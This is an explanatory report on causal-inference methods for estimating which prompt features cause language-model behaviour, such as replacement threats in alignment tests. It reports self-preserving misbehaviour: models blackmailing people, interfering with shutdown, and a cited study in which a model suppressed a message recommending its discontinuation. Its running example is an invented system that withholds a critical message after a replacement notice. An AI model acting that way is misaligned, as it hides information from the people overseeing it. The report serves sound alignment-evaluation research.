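# Estimating which features of a prompt cause a language model's behaviour

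## Defining the effect of a text feature on a model

A large language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces another text in response. Small changes to the prompt can change the response a great deal, and much AI safety research consists of changing prompts and recording what the model does. Researchers have reported, for example, that models blackmail people when the prompt describes a plan to replace the model, or that they interfere with their own shutdown. Most such reports make the causal claim that some property of the prompt, such as the threat of replacement, produced the behaviour. The methods for checking these claims and measuring the size of the effect come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened under other conditions.

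Political scientists first worked out how to apply these methods to texts read by people. In *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, Fong and Grimmer (2016) had survey participants rate anonymised biographies of candidates for the US Congress and estimated which features of a biography affected the ratings. They found that military service raised ratings and a legal career lowered them. In *How to make causal inferences using texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022; preprint 2018) set out a general procedure for studies in which a text is the cause or the outcome.

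### The replacement notice

The following example and its numbers are invented. An AI system reads a company's staff messages each morning and forwards to the chief executive the ones she should see. In one message, an engineer writes that the system lost two customer complaints last month. Some prompts also contain a notice that the company will replace the system on Friday. Does the notice make the system withhold the engineer's message?

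*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes a test similar to the invented example. The study uses eleven simulated settings in which a model can do something its users would disapprove of. In one of them, the model picks out messages for a CEO, and one of the messages recommends discontinuing the AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suppressed that message in 198 of 3,414 runs, and Claude Opus 4.5 in none of 326. These counts show how often the behaviour occurs but not how much the threat contributes to it, because the threat is part of the message and is present in every run. The researchers varied threats separately in some of the other settings, but not in this one. In the invented example, the notice and the message are separate pieces of text, so one can be removed while the other stays.

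Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the system withholds the message in run $i$ and 0 if it passes the message on. Each run has two potential outcomes: $Y_i(1)$, the result if the prompt contains the notice, and $Y_i(0)$, the result if it does not. The effect of the notice on that run is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, which nobody can observe directly because a run either had the notice or didn't. This is the "fundamental problem of causal inference", usually credited to Donald Rubin and to Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. The textbook section *8.2 Problem of causal inference* gives a medical example in which a patient called Joyce gets the standard treatment and lives another four years, and her doctors never learn that she would have died after one year with the new surgery.

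Researchers usually estimate the mean effect, $E[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)]$, instead of the effect in a single case. This mean is called the average treatment effect, and random assignment makes it measurable. Suppose we flip a coin before each of 1,000 runs and insert the notice on heads. Because the flips are independent of everything else about the runs, the two groups differ on average only in the notice. If the system withholds the message in 12% of runs with the notice and 4% of runs without it, the estimated effect is 8 percentage points.

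### One text, or a feature of many texts

Those 8 points come from comparing two exact texts, this prompt with this notice and the same prompt without it. Fong and Grimmer (2016) write such an effect as $Y(t) - Y(t')$ for two texts $t$ and $t'$. Companies measure the same kind of effect when they A/B test two versions of a web page. This comparison is enough if the company has already drafted its notice and only wants to know whether to send that draft.

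The claim that threats of replacement make models withhold information is more general. It is meant to cover threats in any form, whether blunt or kind, and whether they come in a memo, a calendar entry or an overheard remark in a chat log. Researchers nearly always want to make general claims of this kind. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2021) reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals that used a text as the treatment, and in all but one the researchers were interested in some feature of the text. The paper uses the term "latent treatment" for what this report calls a text feature, a property that can be changed only by changing the text.

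The codebook function, $g$, is the rule for deciding which texts have a feature. It takes a text and returns 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. It can be a keyword search, a trained classifier or a research assistant with a page of instructions. Egami and colleagues give the example of coding whether a candidate is a lawyer, where $g$ could look for the word "lawyer" alone or also for "attorney", "JD" and "law school". Different rules define different features, each with its own effect. Suppose one codebook function for the replacement notice searches for the word "replace", while another relies on a reader to judge whether the company plans to stop using the system. The sentence "IT will retire the assistant on Friday" gets a 0 from the first and a 1 from the second. An analyst who can choose between them after seeing the results can also choose the result, so Egami and colleagues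 want $g$ fixed before anyone opens the data used to measure the effect.

The definition of the effect also depends on whether the feature is a property of the text alone or of how the reader perceives it. For Fong and Grimmer, $g$ depends only on the text. If the notice is on page 30 of a long prompt and has no influence on the model, the prompt still counts as containing the notice, and the effect is still that of containing it. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) instead includes the reader's perception in the set-up and assumes that readers recognise the feature correctly, which is reasonable when particular words give it away. The text-only definition seems safer for a model, because its perception is hard to check. Under this definition, though, a small effect could mean either that the model registered the notice but behaved much the same, or that it barely registered the notice.

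Everything else in the prompt that affects the response, and that the analyst has not coded, goes into the unmeasured features, $B$. In the example these might include the tone of the prompt, its length, the date, and whether the system has instructions to pursue some goal. Fong and Grimmer assume that some such list exists, so that two texts with the same value of $g$ and the same $B$ draw the same response on average. They do not assume that anyone knows the list. The potential outcome then becomes $Y(z, b)$, the response to a text whose feature has the value $z$ and whose other features have the value $b$, and the average effect of the feature is

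$$\text{ATE} = \sum_{b} \big( E[Y(1,b)] - E[Y(0,b)] \big)\, \Pr(B = b).$$

The overall effect of the notice is the average effect of adding it to each version of the rest of the prompt, weighted by how common each version is. The arithmetic is easier to see in an invented case with only one unmeasured feature, which is whether the prompt gives the system a goal such as "protect the company's growth".

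| Rest of the prompt | Share of prompts | Withheld without notice | Withheld with notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 70% | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| Goal | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

The average effect is $0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 30 = 11.1$ points. A researcher who tests a single pair of prompts will find 3 or 30, depending on the pair, and either result would be correct for that pair. If 80% of prompts contained a goal, the average would be 24.6 points, even with the same system and the same notice. An average effect therefore depends on both the model and the population of prompts, and a paper that reports one without describing the prompts defines it incompletely. Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, tuned their settings until the unwanted behaviour appeared, and they say it is unclear how well the results carry over to more natural settings.

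The formula applies the same weights, $\Pr(B = b)$, to the prompts with the notice and to those without. "Holding everything else constant" here means only that the rest of the text, which may vary from prompt to prompt, has the same distribution in both groups. If we simply compare existing prompts that contain the notice with existing prompts that don't, the rest of the text may be distributed differently in the two groups, even if we assign prompts to runs at random.

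### What has to be true

The formula defines a quantity. Estimating it from data takes some assumptions, and Egami and colleagues begin with three that any experiment needs.

No interference means that the response in one run depends only on the prompt in that run. Studies with human participants often have to assume this. In Fong and Grimmer's 2016 study, each participant rated up to four biographies, so one biography could have affected the rating of a later one, though the paper sees little reason to think so. A model that starts every run from a blank context can't be affected by earlier runs. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, compared people and models on the same shopping questions. Each person answered forty questions in a row, while the model got each question in a separate call. Interference becomes possible again when a system keeps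 a memory between runs. If Monday's prompt announced the replacement and Tuesday's prompt did not, a system with a memory would still have that information on Tuesday.

Random assignment means that the text a reader gets is unrelated to how that reader would respond. As an example of a violation, Fong and Grimmer describe a committed partisan who reacts more strongly to negative advertisements and sees fewer of them because of the media he follows. In their 2016 paper, they argued that random assignment of texts was enough to identify the effects of the features inside them, assuming that the coded features carry the whole effect of a text on the reader. In the later paper, they dropped that assumption and no longer concluded that random assignment was enough.

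Overlap is the condition that every version of the rest of the text occurs both with the feature and without it. If it fails, at least one term in the sum can't be estimated, because no such prompts exist. Suppose that some prompts name the successor system, "Atlas 2". A prompt can hardly name a successor when there is no replacement, so there are no prompts for the term "successor named, no notice". Fong and Grimmer offer two remedies. One is to code the naming of a successor as a separate feature and adjust for it. The other is to treat it as part of "notice of replacement" and average over it. Overlap also explains why $B$ can't simply be "the text". Pryzant and colleagues had earlier proposed comparing responses with and without a feature while conditioning on the full text. As Fong and Grimmer point out, a given text either has the feature or lacks it, so conditioning on the full text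 leaves nothing to compare.

The no-interference assumption usually includes a second one, that the treatment has no hidden versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the medical example of *starting breastfeeding*, which covers mothers who stop within three months and mothers who don't, mothers who supplement with other food, and milk given from a bottle. The effect on an infant's weight depends on which of these versions a study happened to contain. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for prompts. An edit to a prompt is an exact change of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, but it changes the meaning in several ways at once, because the new words bring their own grammar, associations and statistics along with the attribute that the researcher had in mind. The paper lists three ways to respond,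 taken from the literature on treatments with several versions: specify the treatment so narrowly that the versions stop mattering, try many wordings and show that the effect is stable across them, or find conditions under which an average over the wordings is still meaningful. Fong and Grimmer's formula can be read as an average over wordings, with $B$ representing the differences in wording, so it gives a definite answer only relative to a stated collection of wordings.

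### When the reader is a model

Several of the difficulties with human readers shrink or vanish when the reader is a model, most notably the fundamental problem of causal inference. A researcher can give the same model two versions of a prompt from the same starting point, whereas a voter who has read one biography can't forget it before reading another. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) sorted prompts into polite and non-polite ones, rewrote each into its opposite, and sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo, so it could compare the lengths of the two responses for every prompt.

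Running each prompt once gives only one draw of the system's behaviour. A model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to a withheld message in one run and not in the next. The stable quantity is the probability $p(x)$ that the system withholds the message after prompt $x$, which repeated runs can estimate as precisely as the budget allows. Gui and Toubia took 50 samples for each combination of product and price. That is plenty for an everyday choice such as whether to buy a product, but far too few for rare behaviour. If a system withholds the message 1% of the time, a set of 50 runs will contain no such case about three times in five.

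Researchers can also control the randomness in a model's output. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats sampling as adding a random number to each possible next word's score and choosing the word with the highest total. The method infers random numbers that could have produced a finished text, then reuses them after an intervention on the model. Applied to a prompt, the same idea would let us ask whether a system that withheld the message this morning would still have withheld it without the notice, given the same random numbers. We can't do this with a person. The average effect doesn't depend on how outcomes are paired, but the answer for a single case can, because another way of adding the randomness could give the same probabilities and pair the outcomes differently.

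Self-selection is also not a problem, because a model doesn't choose what it reads, and a single fixed model has no moods, party or media diet that could differ between the prompts with the notice and the prompts without. The model must stay the same throughout, which is why Gui and Toubia used one dated version of gpt-4o-mini. A silent update by the provider halfway through would otherwise mean comparing an old model with a new one. Selection returns in data from ordinary use, because people choose which model to use. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) describe readers who like concise prose, pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries highly, so the ratings partly reflect the readers' tastes. Their solution relies on the fact that a model without memory responds to its input and its internal randomness, whoever is asking. They add that this fails in repeated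 or multi-round use, where the conversation comes to reflect the user.

Separating the effects of different features within a text remains just as hard as before. Running each of two prompts ten thousand times measures the difference between them to within about a percentage point. But those runs add no information about other ways of writing the notice, and they can't separate its effect from that of whatever else changed between the two texts. Human studies average over people and texts, while a study of one model can average only over texts. The number of different prompts therefore limits what one can conclude about a feature, which is easy to forget when running each prompt many times takes little effort. This difficulty is partly offset because, as Fong and Grimmer remark, the text contains every possible confounder (anything that varies along with the feature and also affects the response),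 so a researcher who thinks of one can go back and code it.

Models also fill in details that a prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia told the model that it was a customer in a grocery store and varied the price of 40 products between zero and twice the regular price. The model's answers about what it had paid for the product last time and what a competing product cost both rose with today's price. Raising the price of one product therefore, in effect, also made the shop more expensive. The simulated demand curve was an upside-down U, whereas about 1,000 human participants followed the textbook pattern and bought less as the price rose.

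*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) seems to overstate the case when it presents this as a basic difference between models and human participants, whom researchers can keep blind to the experimental conditions. People who read a short invented scenario also draw conclusions about what it leaves unsaid, a problem that Fong and Grimmer discuss, citing earlier work by Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey. The real difference, as Gui and Toubia point out, is that a human shopper's income and neighbourhood stay the same whatever price is shown, while a simulated shopper has only what the prompt suggests.

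Whether this counts as confounding depends on the question. Gui and Toubia wanted to know how people would react to a price change if nothing else changed, so for them the imaginary expensive shop is a source of bias. The question in the running example is about the system itself. If the notice leads the system to treat the company as failing, or the whole scene as a test, and it withholds the message for that reason, the notice still caused the withholding, and the average effect rightly includes it. But the explanation becomes doubtful, because a real effect of the notice may not be evidence that the system was trying to preserve itself.

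### Text on both sides

So far we have treated $Y$ as 0 or 1, but the system produces text, and someone has to decide whether that text amounts to withholding. The treatment and the outcome are therefore both texts. Egami and colleagues studied text as a treatment and text as an outcome separately, and left the combination for future work.

The obstacle on the outcome side is simple. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, observe that one cannot subtract one text from another in any meaningful way, so $Y(1) - Y(0)$ has no sense until a scoring function has turned each text into a number. The outcome needs a codebook function of its own. Writing $R$ for the system's response and $g_{\text{out}}$ for this second rule, the effect becomes

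$$\sum_b E\big[g_{\text{out}}(R(1,b)) - g_{\text{out}}(R(0,b))\big]\Pr(B=b).$$

In current research, the second rule is usually a judge, another language model that classifies the responses. For each setting, Järviniemi and colleagues gave their judges a written description of the specific behaviour to look for, such as suppressing one particular message. A general instruction to look for bad behaviour would have left the outcome undefined. They revised the instructions until the judges rarely disagreed with the human authors.

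Even a specific rule leaves decisions to make. Suppose the system passes on the engineer's message, but as item 40 of 40, under the summary "some feedback from engineering". A lenient rule counts the message as passed on, while a strict one counts it as withheld. If the notice mainly causes the system to bury the message in this way, its effect is close to zero under the lenient rule and large under the strict one, and each figure is correct for the outcome its rule defines. Unlike a button press, a judge's verdict can also be affected by what the judge reads. If the judge's input includes the notice, the notice may sway the verdict as well as the system's behaviour, and the difference in means will combine the two effects.

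Wibisono and Wang go further and learn both scoring functions from the data. Their method finds a score for the treatment text and a score for the outcome text that correlate as strongly as possible among otherwise comparable cases. In their example, an AI tool suggests wording to a doctor, and the method might find that suggestions with a concrete plan go with final notes that have fuller follow-up plans. This is useful for searching when nobody knows what to look for, but people still have to read examples afterwards to give the score a label like "concreteness".

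### Percentage points and odds

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer to measure effects in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, rather than in percentage points. In their example, a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first makes the behaviour five times as common while the second hardly changes how common it is. The first rise multiplies the odds by about 5.2, and the second by about 1.17. On this scale, the steps from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% are all about the same size, because each roughly doubles the odds.

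Their statistical model, a logistic regression, builds this in. For a prompt with the factors $F_1, \dots, F_{12}$ (a threat, a conflict of goals, the date and so on) it sets

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}),$$

so that each factor multiplies the odds by some amount, whatever the other factors are. When the researchers pool several models and settings, every combination of model and setting gets its own starting level $\alpha$, while the contributions of the factors stay the same. This is convenient, since a setting in which the behaviour is rare and one in which it is common can then contribute to the same estimate. It is also an assumption, and factors need not combine so neatly.

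Whether an effect looks stable can depend on the scale used to measure it. In the table above, the notice adds 3 percentage points when the prompt contains no goal and 30 when it does, but it multiplies the odds by about four in both cases. Whether a goal "makes the system more sensitive to threats" therefore can't be answered without specifying the scale.

Pooling different kinds of prompt can change an odds ratio even when the ratio is the same for each kind and nothing is wrong with the data. With the two rows pooled, the system withholds the message in 6.7% of prompts without the notice and in 17.8% with it. The difference is 11.1 points, the same as the earlier average. But the odds increase by a factor of only about three, compared with four in each row, because odds ratios do not average across rows the way percentage-point differences do. A reported odds ratio should therefore come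 with a note on whether it applies within one kind of prompt or after pooling.

Percentage points are the better unit for counting the damage. An increase of four points means 400 more withheld messages in every 10,000 mornings, whether the rate started at 1% or at 50%. Odds are more useful for comparing how strongly different factors affect a model's behaviour across settings with very different starting rates, which is what Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to do. They are of little help when the behaviour never occurs, because the ratio between two odds of zero is undefined. Most of the first versions of their settings produced no cases of the behaviour, so the researchers had to look for changes that would produce some.

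## Searching for features that matter, and how the search overfits

The running example started with a suspected cause, the replacement notice, but often there isn't one. A company may know only that its system withheld 60 messages in 3,000 runs, and want to find out what those prompts had in common. Someone then has to search the texts for a feature, and the codebook function $g$ is the result of that search.

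### Where candidate features come from

Most researchers start by reading transcripts. For example, someone reads a few dozen, notices that the system seems to withhold messages when the prompt mentions a budget, and writes a rule to detect mentions of budgets. Egami and colleagues point out that even in traditional hand-coding, people read at least some of the documents before they write the codebook.

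Language models can now read responses and suggest how they differ. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) collected responses from two versions of a model to the same prompts. They gave about 20 pairs of responses to another language model, which wrote a sentence on how the two versions differed. To check the method, they secretly told one version to adopt a persona. In every trial, at least one sentence named the right persona. About a third of the sentences missed it, usually describing a related but vaguer trait, and nearly all of these also passed the statistical test. Other systems, such as the one in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), also edit the prompts to test their guesses.

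In a second method, people sort a few hundred prompts into categories, and a classifier learns to reproduce their decisions on the rest. This saves labour, but people still have to get the categories from theory or from reading, because the classifier only learns their boundaries.

Topic models need no labels. They group words that tend to occur together into topics and describe every document by the share that each topic takes up. Because the shares add up to one, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one topic. Suppose a prompt is 30% threats, 50% instructions and 20% small talk. Raising the threats to 50% means cutting 20 points from the other two, so a change in the system's behaviour could come from the extra threats or from the reduced instructions. Fong and Grimmer conclude that the effect of a single topic is difficult or impossible to interpret. They also reject the simpler approach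 of treating each word as a feature, because it is hard to interpret what the presence of one word means.

More recent work uses sparse autoencoders, neural networks that represent each text with a few active units from a large set. Many of these units correspond to a recognisable concept. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, select the units that best predict an outcome and have a language model describe each one. For online headlines, their method produced the hypotheses that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more engagement and that headlines with questions to the reader get less. Across three real datasets, 45 of its 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any competing method. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, use sparse autoencoders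 to propose features and then to generate texts that vary in them.

A feature can predict an outcome without influencing it. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) cite an earlier finding that talk of national parks predicts a politician's party. This is because public land is unevenly spread across the states, not because parks are a partisan subject. A search for predictive features therefore yields candidates whose effects researchers still have to measure.

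### The supervised Indian Buffet Process

Fong and Grimmer wanted features that relate to the response and that a text can have in any combination. They adapted an existing model, the Indian Buffet Process, named after diners who take as many dishes as they like. Their supervised version assumes that texts and responses arise in three steps.

1. Each text $i$ gets a row of zeros and ones, $Z_i$, with a one for every feature it has. Feature $k$ turns up with probability $\pi_k$, and the model makes each further feature rarer than the one before.
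2. Each feature has a list of numbers, $A_k$, which gives for every word how much more or less often it occurs when the feature is present. The word counts of the text, $X_i$, are the sum of the lists for its features plus noise: $X_i \sim N(Z_iA,\ \sigma_X^2 I)$.
3. Each feature also adds an amount $\beta_k$ to the reader's response, again with noise: $Y_i \sim N(Z_i\beta,\ \tau^{-1})$.

The researcher sees only the words and the responses, and has to infer the features from them. The fitting algorithm starts with a guess at how common each feature is, which words are on its list, and how it affects the response. For each text and each feature, it computes the probability that the text has the feature, based on how common the feature is, how well the text's words match the feature's list, and how well the response matches the feature's effect. It then uses these probabilities to re-estimate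 the prevalences, word lists and effects, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

The third ingredient makes the method "supervised", but it also causes a problem. Suppose a biography only hints at military service, but its reader rated it warmly. If the algorithm's current estimate is that military service raises ratings, the warm rating increases the probability it assigns to the feature being present. An analyst who then compared the ratings of "military" and "non-military" biographies would find a gap that the sorting had partly created. Fong and Grimmer therefore leave out the response when they apply the fitted model to new texts, and infer the features from the words alone.

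The researchers collected 1,246 biographies of congressional candidates from Wikipedia. The 1,886 participants rated them on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), which gave 5,303 ratings with a mean of 62.3. The researchers fitted the model to half of the ratings many times under different settings, scored each solution on how coherent the top words of each feature were, and chose by eye from the highest-scoring ones. They defend this use of judgement by arguing that choosing between a solution that contains military service and one that contains legal training means choosing which hypothesis to test. But they insist that the analyst must choose before seeing any effects. They settled on ten features and estimated the effects from the other half of the ratings.

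| Feature, with some of its top words | Effect on rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Military record (combat, rank, marine corps) | +3.21 | 1.34 to 5.12 |
| Military service (war, enlisted, army) | +4.00 | 1.53 to 6.45 |
| Advanced degree (master arts, phd) | +2.43 | 0.49 to 4.38 |
| Political career (elected, house, democratic) | −2.26 | −4.26 to −0.24 |
| Legal career (law school, juris doctor, law firm) | −2.34 | −4.28 to −0.29 |

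The effects are small, and three of the five intervals that exclude zero come within half a point of it. Still, if none of the features had an effect, ten tests would produce an average of only 0.5 such intervals. The estimates assume that the features don't interact, so that a law degree counts against a veteran as much as it does against anyone else.

### Categories that depend on the coin flips

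Egami and colleagues find two faults in studies that use the same texts to discover categories and to estimate effects. One concerns what the study is estimating. Statisticians judge a method by imagining the experiment repeated many times, each with a new random assignment. The method is unbiased if its estimates average out to the true effect over these repetitions, and consistent if they approach that effect as the sample grows. Both properties require every repetition to estimate the same effect.

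In their illustration, two of four people receive a treatment, and then each of the four talks about one political topic. Persons 1 and 2 talk about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes if not. Persons 3 and 4 talk about polarisation if treated and about immigration if not. The researcher doesn't know this, and makes one category for each topic she comes across. There are six ways to choose which two people are treated. The last column of the table, which is not in the original example, gives the estimated effect of the treatment on talking about taxes.

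| Treated | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Categories found | Effect on "taxes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | morals | morals | immigration | immigration | 2 | no such category |
| 1 and 3 | morals | taxes | polarisation | immigration | 4 | −50 points |
| 1 and 4 | morals | taxes | immigration | polarisation | 4 | −50 points |
| 2 and 3 | taxes | morals | polarisation | immigration | 4 | −50 points |
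| 2 and 4 | taxes | morals | immigration | polarisation | 4 | −50 points |
| 3 and 4 | taxes | taxes | polarisation | polarisation | 2 | −100 points |

The true effect on taxes is −50 points, because half of the people would talk about taxes without the treatment and nobody would with it. But if the coin flips pick persons 1 and 2, no one mentions taxes, so the researcher doesn't create that category and has no estimate for that row. The other five rows average −60. If she had put taxes in her codebook beforehand, the first row would have contributed a zero, and the six estimates would average −50, with the same people and the same treatment.

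Egami and colleagues call this the "fundamental problem of causal inference with latent variables". It affects prompts as well as responses. The supervised Indian Buffet Process uses the ratings to help determine the features, so different raters of the same biographies could produce a different list. A researcher studying the AI system might invent the outcome "buried under a vague heading" because several such cases happened to turn up in the runs she read. Even with a fixed set of categories, classifiers trained on different sets of runs may draw the boundaries in different places.

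Fixing the categories before reading anything removes the problem but misses whatever nobody thought of. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) offers a compromise, in which a sparse autoencoder learns its features from an outside collection of texts and the researchers don't filter them by how well they predict the outcome. Researchers can also assume that every randomisation would have led to the same codebook. They have to take this almost entirely on trust with human participants, but with a language model they can at least check it by randomising again, rerunning the prompts and seeing whether a fresh reader comes up with the same categories.

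### Two hundred features that do nothing

Overfitting, the other fault, is more familiar: an analyst finds a pattern that exists in the sample but not in the population. Its size is easy to work out in an invented case. Suppose the system withholds a message in 10% of runs whatever the prompt contains. A researcher runs 200 different prompts once each and codes 200 unrelated features, each of which is present in half of the prompts. For every feature she compares 100 responses with it and 100 without it. The standard error of the difference is

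$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{100} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{100}} \approx 0.042,$$

or 4.2 percentage points. A difference of more than about 8.3 points in either direction therefore counts as significant at the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$. By definition, 5% of features with no effect cross that threshold, so she can expect about ten discoveries. The largest spurious increase averages close to 12 points, which could mean 16 withheld messages with the feature and 4 without it. On its own, that result has a p-value of about 0.005 and looks convincing.

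More data makes the false effects smaller but not less common. With 10,000 responses on each side, the largest spurious increase shrinks to just over one point, but about ten features still pass the significance test. Real effects can also be exaggerated. If a feature truly adds 4 points, its effect will be significant in the study with 100 responses on each side only when noise raises the estimate above 8.3 points, more than twice the real size.

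Here the researcher at least knows that she tried 200 features. Someone who skims transcripts, discards a hundred passing impressions and tests only the most striking one has done much the same search, but reports a single test.

Validation by reading should in principle weed out accidental patterns, but Egami and colleagues doubt that it is enough, because people are good at justifying patterns in text after the fact. One of the ten features from the biographies has "star", "bronze", "germany", "yale", "football" and "maternal" among its top words. Fong and Grimmer admit that a few of their features are incoherent, but a determined reader could probably interpret this one as describing a decorated scholar-athlete from a good family. Patterns in prompts are no harder to explain. If the system seems to withhold more after long prompts, the length may make it follow its instructions less reliably,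 and if it withholds more after short ones, they may give it too little context to identify the message as important. An explanation adds very little support if it would have been just as easy to find one for the opposite result.

Analysts can also search over the wording of a codebook, especially when a language model applies it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several paraphrases of the instructions, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Where the original labels showed no effect, a dishonest analyst could get a significant one in 94.4% of cases by choosing the right combination of model and paraphrase. An honest analyst who picked a single reasonable combination would still have reached a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases with the largest models, more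 often by missing a real effect than by finding a false one.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists easier search over what to measure as one promise of language models for behavioural science. This also makes false findings easier to produce. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested existing AI investigators and found that between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false.

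### Tuning a scenario until the model misbehaves

Alignment researchers seldom test 200 features at once. More often they keep changing one scenario until the model misbehaves, which is also a search. Using the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure its effect is called circular analysis, or double dipping.

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) shows how misleading it can be to select features using the same data that later test them. The researchers had brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks. They used all the scans to pick the points in one brain region that responded differently between any two conditions, and only then divided the scans into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, but random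 numbers in place of the scans gave equivalent results. After the researchers corrected the selection step, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the classifier still identified the kind of object with about 75% accuracy, but it could no longer identify the task. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42% contained at least one circular analysis, though the researchers don't think all of these papers were wrong in their main claims.

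Järviniemi and colleagues warn that in alignment testing, the same mistake can look like evidence of self-preservation. Suppose that the system withholds the engineer's message 4% of the time, with or without the replacement notice. A researcher who suspects that the notice causes the withholding writes 40 drafts of the scenario, all of which include it, and runs each draft 50 times. Most drafts yield one to three withheld messages, but the best one will typically yield five or six, or about 11%, by luck. She keeps that draft, deletes the notice, runs it another 50 times and gets the usual two. The drop from 11% to 4% looks like an effect of deleting the notice, but the rate would have dropped just as far if she had rerun the draft unchanged. This is regression to the mean, in which a result chosen for being extreme tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. *Ten common statistical mistakes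 to watch out for* describes the same error with neurons. Researchers find no overall change after an intervention, split the cells by their activity beforehand, and find that the less active ones have become more active.

Fresh runs of the winning draft would expose this kind of luck, and they are easy to do with a language model. They don't protect against luck in the wording. Models can react strongly to accidents of phrasing, so among many drafts there may be one that consistently leads to withholding in 30% of runs because of some odd combination of phrases. The researcher selected that combination with the notice in it. Deleting the notice breaks up the combination, and the rate may well fall towards the average, but deleting a paragraph about the car park might have done the same. The drop is a real effect for this pair of texts, but it is poor evidence about threats in general, because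 the researcher searched only for drafts that worked with the notice.

Reusing data is not always an error. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to the blanket rule that a researcher may use data only once, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues condemn reuse only where the selection can affect the result even when there is no real effect. A researcher who tuned the scenario to raise the average rate across versions with and without the notice would favour neither version. That removes the most obvious bias, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues found that, in brain imaging, selecting on a sum and then testing a difference does not guarantee that the test is independent of the selection.

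Järviniemi and colleagues accept tuning when the aim is only to show that a model's safeguards can fail, as in red-teaming, where people attack a system to find its weaknesses. If the system withholds the engineer's message in one of the 2,000 runs, that proves that this can happen, and a company that had ruled it out has something to fix. The number of earlier drafts matters only if the researcher also says how often the system withholds messages, or that the notice is the reason.

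## Separating discovery from estimation

Both faults of searching come from using the same data to find a feature and to measure its effect, so the obvious fix is to use different data for each. Machine-learning researchers have long tested classifiers on examples held back from training. Egami and colleagues adapted this practice into a procedure for texts, in which the analyst chooses the codebook function $g$ using one set of texts and applies it to another.

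### Five steps

Suppose the company in the running example has records of its 3,000 runs, 60 of which ended in a withheld message, and asks an analyst which features of the prompts make withholding more likely.

1. She randomly divides the runs into a training set and a test set, half and half by default, and puts the test set out of reach. A larger training set allows a more elaborate codebook, while a larger test set gives a more precise estimate. Even preliminary work, such as deciding which words to ignore, may use only the training set. An outside party can keep the test set, so that readers needn't take her word for it.
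2. She searches the training set for a feature, by any method and for as long as she likes. Say she arrives at "the prompt mentions a budget".
3. Still in the training set, she reads prompts to check that $g$ picks out what its label promises, and revises the rule or the label until it does. Then she writes down the label, some example texts, the comparison she will run and any correction for testing several features.
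4. She applies $g$ to the test set, once, and compares the rates of withholding with and without the feature.
5. She reads prompts from the test set to see whether the label still fits. By now she can't change anything, so if it fits badly she needs new data.

The last step matters because the estimate belongs to the rule, whereas everyone who cites it will talk about budgets.

Testing discoveries on fresh responses guards against overfitting. Of the 200 features that do nothing, the best showed 16 withheld messages against 4 by luck, but its expected counts in 200 fresh responses are 10 and 10. If the researcher takes all ten of her false discoveries to the test set, she can expect about 0.5 of them to pass again on average at $p < 0.05$, which is why the third step includes a correction for several tests. The correction has to cover only those ten tests, whether she tried 200 features in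 the training set or 20,000.

The split also means that once the codebook is fixed, new coin flips in the test set can't add or remove a category. Every repetition of the experiment then estimates the same thing, so it makes sense again to ask whether an estimate is biased. The codebook still depends on the coin flips in the training set, so chance has some influence on which question the analyst asks, but no longer on how she answers it. Egami and colleagues liken this to writing a codebook after a pretest.

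### Bank complaints and prison sentences

Egami and colleagues tried the procedure on 113,424 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that takes up customers' complaints with banks and records whether the bank responds in time. They used 10% of the complaints, about 11,000, as the training set for discovery, because that was plenty to find features and left more data for measuring effects. The supervised Indian Buffet Process found five features in the training set.

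| Feature | Some of its top words | Timely response |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | loan, modification, foreclosure | more likely |
| Credit score | credit report, disputed, reporting | more likely |
| Credit card | account, balance, card | more likely |
| Narrative | called, told, hung | less likely |
| Detailed | letter, request, documents | less likely |

The researchers suppose that a complaint about a mortgage or a credit report falls under a standing policy, while a long story about phone calls needs individual attention. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after finding the pattern, and the test set supports only the pattern.

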